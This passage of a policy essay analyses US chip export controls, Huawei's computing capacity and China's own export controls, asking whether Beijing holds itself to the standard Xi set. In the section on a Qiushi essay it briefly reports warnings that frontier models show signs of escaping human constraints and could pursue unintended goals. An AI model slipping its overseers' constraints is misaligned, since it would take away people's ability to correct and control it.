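Huang's supporters answer that single chips are the wrong thing to compare. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that China can make up for weaker chips by joining many of them into large systems. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the machine on show in Shanghai, connects 8,192 chips and does about as many 8-bit operations a second as 25 Nvidia racks of 72 B200 chips each. But Huawei can't give every pair of chips in such a large system a fast connection, so programmers have to keep most of the traffic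 between neighbouring chips.

McGuire had already allowed for this, arguing that the number of systems matters more than the size of each one. The 320,000 top Ascend chips that Epoch expects in 2026 would fill 39 SuperPoDs, and connecting the chips better would not raise that number.

Huang's argument is stronger in the longer run, because the demanding companies that use Nvidia's software have done much to improve it. Huawei is only beginning to benefit in the same way. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also blamed Huawei's chips for delaying that model. If DeepSeek now installs 160,000 Ascends, its engineers will have good reason to solve such problems, and other Chinese companies could use their solutions.

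Selling more Nvidia chips to China would also increase the country's computing power, a drawback Huang tended to pass over. An H200 has the same 8-bit speed as an H100, so half a million of them would add more than half the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output. Those sales might take some orders from Huawei, but as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, most of the H200s would add to China's supply rather than replace Ascends.

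### Why the controls' effect is hard to measure

Epoch's figures measure how far behind China is, but not how much of that gap the controls caused. Estimating that requires knowing what Chinese companies would have bought and built without the controls. Economists often estimate a rule's effect by comparing companies it affects with similar ones it doesn't, but that works badly here because the chip rules apply to every AI developer in China. Comparing blacklisted companies with others doesn't solve the problem, because companies not on the list may also buy Chinese chips in case Washington adds them later.

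The effects of the restrictions are also hard to date. Chinese companies stockpiled memory before the restrictions on it began, so those restrictions reduced production only later. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that stayed legal for a year or more, smugglers supplied other chips, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent the best chips abroad. Chinese laboratories were therefore still using a great deal of American hardware while they stayed an average of seven months behind American ones, so their success in those years can't show how well they would do without it.

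Some of the evidence also fits both sides. According to Duchâtel and colleagues, semiconductors are the only one of Made in China 2025's ten priority areas where China missed its targets. Supporters take this as proof that the controls work. But Kennedy also counts commercial aircraft among China's failures, and chips may be about as hard to master as jet engines, even for a country that can buy every tool. Epoch nevertheless gives reasons to think the controls matter, since Huawei is mainly short of advanced memory and chipmaking machines, both of which the United States and its allies restrict.

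AP and McGuire can both be right because they are looking at different quantities. Suppose a Chinese company would have bought 100 units of computing power from Nvidia if there were no controls. With the controls, it buys 30 from Huawei and rents 10 abroad. The controls have made the company more self-reliant, since 75% of its computing power is now Chinese instead of none, but they have also slowed it down, since its total is 60% lower. Beijing may accept that loss in exchange for being safe from the next American rule, especially if Huawei's output keeps growing.

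The November rule could provide clearer evidence, because it took effect on a single date and closed a route that several leading laboratories were using. If Moonshot's next model takes a year instead of six months, the rule will be an obvious possible explanation, though American companies were making distillation harder at the same time.

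## Whether China holds itself to the same standard

China has responded to the American chip rules partly by making its own chips and partly by introducing its own export controls. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of metals, magnets and battery materials, and in October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of AI models. It has usually cited national security as the reason. Xi addressed his Shanghai appeal to every government, so critics can fairly apply it to China too.

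### Twenty kinds of security

Xi introduced his "holistic approach to national security" in April 2014, at the first meeting of a new National Security Commission that he chairs. He named eleven fields, including culture, ecology and natural resources as well as the armed forces. Officials have since added nine more: finance, food, data, biology, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions and AI.

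China's National Security Law of 2015 is just as broad. It defines national security as the absence of threats to the state's power to govern, its sovereignty and territory, the people's welfare, sustainable economic and social development, and "other major national interests". Almost any sizeable industry affects at least one of these.

The 2015 law lets the state review foreign investment, key technologies and internet services that may affect national security, so a broader definition of national security lets officials stop more deals. The definition doesn't restrict trade by itself, though. A government can call food a security matter and do no more than store grain, and "ecological security" sounds less military in Chinese, where the word for security can also mean safety. Beijing is poorly placed to accuse other governments of defining national security too broadly, but it can still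 object to what they do with the definition.

### Rare earths

China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 its commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. On 9 October 2025 the ministry announced controls on five more, on processing equipment and on some battery materials.

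The October rules also covered trade between other countries. Suppose a German factory makes a magnet worth €100 and sells it to a customer in South Korea. Under the ministry's Announcement No. 61, the factory would have needed a Chinese licence if the magnet contained at least ten cents' worth of controlled Chinese rare earths, because the threshold was 0.1% of the product's value. It would also have needed one if it had made the magnet with Chinese rare-earth technology, wherever the metal came from.

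American export controls work in a similar way. Besides the foreign direct product rule, the US has a rule for foreign goods that contain enough controlled American parts. The usual threshold is 10% or 25% of the product's value, far above China's 0.1%, though some advanced chipmaking equipment has no minimum. A committee of Shanghai lawyers, 上海律协国际法专委会 (2025), used neutral language for the Chinese rules, describing them as strengthening the "extraterritorial effect" of the country's export controls. Chinese officials call the same practice long-arm jurisdiction when the US does it.

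The rules also covered AI directly. The ministry planned to refuse most applications for military uses and to judge case by case any application connected with advanced chips or with AI that had potential military uses. It evidently thought a supplier could reasonably ask what a foreign AI developer was working on before letting it have a scarce material.

The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025 but never took effect, because Beijing suspended the October rules in November as part of its truce with Washington. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. The April licences for the other seven metals remain in force.

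In December 2024, Beijing separately banned, "in principle", sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States. Chipmakers use some of these materials. Beijing has suspended this ban too, and in late November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). It has kept another clause of the December 2024 announcement, which forbids selling dual-use goods to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

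### Nvidia's chips

Beijing has also restricted what Chinese companies buy. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had "backdoors". The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors.

The regulator had some reason to ask, since a government should investigate if it learns that its data centres might contain foreign tracking devices. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, which is roughly what the Chip Security Act would require.

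China's later actions are harder to explain as a precaution. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had said H200s could not enter the country. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch. Approving some of the chips makes little sense if they were unsafe. An analyst told NPR that Beijing wanted companies to build up Chinese suppliers, which fits the on-and-off pattern better.

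The foreign ministry has complained that an American ban on DeepSeek in government agencies overstretches national security. Beijing's instructions about Nvidia went further, because they told private companies what to buy for their own use. They are also harder to check than the US export controls. BIS publishes its thresholds and reasons, so anyone can compare them, but Beijing gave its instructions on the RTX Pro 6000D privately, and outsiders can't tell what threat it had in mind or which chips would be acceptable.

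Still, refusing to buy a product mostly limits a country's own companies, while refusing to sell one limits another country's. Beijing can consistently want Chinese firms to have the option of buying American chips while pushing them towards Huawei. But that push makes it harder for Beijing to describe the loss of American chips as a serious injury.

### Foreign deals

In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus was based in Singapore, but its founders were Chinese. Chinese authorities also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

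Rules that took effect on 1 July gave officials broader powers over such deals, allowing them to unwind completed transactions, block unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology and examine investments that might harm China's strategic interests. Tan (2026) added in *China wants the world to use its AI* that Beijing had set up a channel for reporting people who evade export controls, for example by sending technology through a third country.

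Washington has long blocked Chinese takeovers of American companies on security grounds, so China's power to block deals is not unusual. The Manus order is a harder case because the buyer was American and the company was in Singapore. Beijing based its claim on where the technology came from, which is also how Washington justifies its control over chips made in Taiwan. The security argument for stopping the deal also looks weak. Manus's agent relied partly on Anthropic's model Claude when it launched in 2025, so Meta was unlikely to be acquiring a secret Chinese frontier model.

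### Exporting models

Ten days before Xi spoke in Shanghai, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks, that China's commerce ministry had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and the state planning agency attended the talks. The officials considered limits on both closed and more open models, including unreleased models. One source said they also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in start-ups.

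They had not decided anything. Two of the sources said the scope was still under discussion and the limits might apply only to future models. The talks were continuing four days after the speech, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). So Xi praised open source while his commerce ministry was asking companies how much of their work to keep in China.

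On 16 October the ministry and the science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The prohibited ones include systems that generate malicious code, AI agents built for national defence, and the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Models with 2 trillion parameters or more could need a licence, and Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that threshold (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

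The draft is milder than the July reports suggested. Xinhua explained that the need for an export licence depends on whether the technology itself leaves China. Foreign customers can keep using a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (the connection through which other software sends requests to a model) without the developer needing a licence. The developer will need one to install the model abroad, though the ministry can grant it automatically if the developer runs the model on its own cloud servers.

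Publishing a restricted model for anyone to download would also qualify for an automatic licence, which the commerce ministry's spokesperson said would be granted almost as soon as a company applied. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so nobody would have to recall K3. Xi's promise of openness would still hold, but releasing a restricted model would require a licence. If relations worsened, or a model turned out to be unusually dangerous, officials could start examining applications that they now intend to approve automatically.

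Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version. Part of the draft has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies.

The draft AI controls are narrower than the order that Washington gave Anthropic in June, which barred foreigners from using two models. Rebecca Arcesati asked in the DigiChina forum whether Beijing was interested in such controls because it feared unsafe AI or because it worried about losing know-how. The draft suggests both, since it lists tools for writing malicious code, a recognisable danger, as well as methods for designing AI chips in three dimensions. A foreign company that learned the chip methods would become a stronger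 competitor but would not obviously threaten China.

The same draft would restrict 12 solar technologies, for which the security argument is much weaker. China would ban the export of methods for making perovskite cells, a promising new type of solar cell, but let its companies keep selling the panels. That is what a country would do to keep a profitable industry at home. The spokesperson said that solar technology had growing uses in "sensitive fields", and one of the restricted cell types does have applications in space.

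Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, defended the draft in more openly economic terms. He said the catalogue protects China's "economic and technological rights and interests", according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). He also wanted to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" the most advanced Chinese technology. Many American supporters of the chip controls use similar reasoning.

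### The *Qiushi* essay

A month after the draft, the Communist Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. It also says that criminals used AI in 2026 to attack water and electricity systems in several cities.

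Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The essay may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. But a party journal probably wouldn't print such a warning if the leadership thought AI was an ordinary commercial product.

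Later in the essay, Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of turning AI into a security issue and a political tool through repeated rounds of unilateral export controls, and repeats Xi's sentence on overstretching almost word for word. *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter version on 27 November that kept the warning about human survival and left out the complaint about export controls.

The two positions are compatible. Qing Yuan argues that AI risks cross borders, so no country can manage them alone, and that unilateral controls destroy the trust governments need to manage them together. But by this reasoning, the dispute is about whether one government may act on the danger by itself, rather than whether AI is a security matter. That objection would also apply to Beijing's October draft, which is a unilateral export control.

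### China's reply

Chinese officials say that their controls are countermeasures against American ones. The order of events often supports them.

| Chinese measure | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium and other materials to the United States | 2 December: BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China |
| 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 April: Trump announced tariffs on most of the world |
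| 9 October 2025: wider rare-earth controls | 29 September: BIS issued its affiliates rule |
| 6 January 2026: ban on dual-use goods for Japan's military | November 2025: Japan's prime minister said an attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force |
| 22 June 2026: ban on dual-use exports to ten American companies | 8 June: the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list of Chinese military companies |

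The law firm Squire Patton Boggs gives the dates for October 2025, and the Japanese trade-security body CISTEC gives those for June 2026. Beijing's October rules came ten days after the American rule, so retaliation is plausible. But ministries rarely write such detailed rules in ten days, so Beijing had probably prepared them earlier and was waiting for an occasion to issue them.

The defence that China is responding in kind is weaker for the April 2025 licences. Beijing introduced them in response to tariffs, which are a trade dispute, but justified them on national security grounds. In the Japanese case, Beijing imposed the ban in response to a politician's remark about using force near Taiwan. Beijing sees the remark as a matter of China's security, but it was not an export control, so the ban can't be a response in kind.

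A more awkward example came less than three weeks after Xi's speech. Washington had banned new imports of several kinds of foreign equipment, including advanced robots, and blocked imports from 43 Chinese companies over forced labour. On 5 August the commerce ministry retaliated with five measures, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). One of them was China's first national security investigation under its foreign trade law, into printers and copiers. There is some basis for the concern, since these machines can store sensitive documents. But the ministry presented the investigation as part of its retaliation, which makes the security rationale look like a pretext.

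Beijing also says that its controls are lawful and don't discriminate. The claim of lawfulness is easy to accept but proves little, since American chip rules are lawful under American law too. China's Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government act to protect "national security and interests", and interests can include almost anything. The ministry used the same wording on 24 July 2026, a week after Xi's speech, when it put 14 European organisations on its control list, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government. The law also explicitly allows reciprocal measures against countries that abuse export controls.

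Non-discrimination is harder to defend because it conflicts with the claim about countermeasures, which have to single out the offending country. The April 2025 licences don't discriminate, since they apply to all destinations. But the gallium ban applies only to the United States, and *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (2026), a review of Chinese export controls by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the January 2026 measure against Japan as clearly aimed at one country. In February Beijing also barred dual-use exports to 20 named Japanese organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Export control order including 20 Japanese entities under dual-use export control restrictions* (2026).

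Finally, Chinese officials say their controls leave civilian trade open. In October 2025 the commerce ministry promised to approve rare-earth exports for legitimate civilian uses. Some of its measures follow that principle. The January ban, for example, covers Japanese military users and anyone who would help strengthen Japan's armed forces, which is narrower than an American licence requirement for every hospital in China.

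The gallium ban had no such limit. Until Beijing suspended it, an American maker of LED lights faced much the same refusal as a maker of military radar. Licences for civilian buyers can also come too late. Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it was short of rare-earth magnets.

### What the double standard proves

These measures make China's complaints about long-arm jurisdiction less convincing. Other governments can point to the German magnet or to Manus and ask whether China wants to end the practice or only to stop others from using it against China. Beijing could make its case stronger by saying which of its own controls it would give up under a common rule, but Xi did not offer to give up any.

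Critics can also argue that China's behaviour suggests powerful states regard such controls as a normal way to protect themselves, whatever they say in speeches. Once China had a near-monopoly on something other countries needed, it wrote rules much like those of the United States, down to the provisions on foreign-made goods. But two rivals that each hold a monopoly are a poor sample of what governments in general consider acceptable. China also wrote several of its rules in reply to American ones, so it may have copied them only because it wanted an equally strong weapon.

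Neither conclusion shows that the American rules are proportionate. Even if China's ban on gallium went too far, that doesn't mean Washington needs to require a licence for a hospital's H200 chip. Whether it does need to doesn't depend on China's restrictions on gallium, dysprosium or anything else.

The same objection applies to the United States. When China announced its October 2025 controls, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called them a "global supply chain power grab", though Washington had been applying its own export rules to foreign-made chips for years. Dismissing Xi's complaint because China does the same thing would mean dismissing Greer's too, and both complaints may be right.

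Most governments have no monopoly on chips or rare earths, and they don't need to decide whether Washington or Beijing is more consistent in its complaints. Brazil, for instance, helped found WAICO, and its companies have depended on American licences for advanced chips since November. It could take Xi's sentence at face value and ask both governments to justify their controls by that standard.
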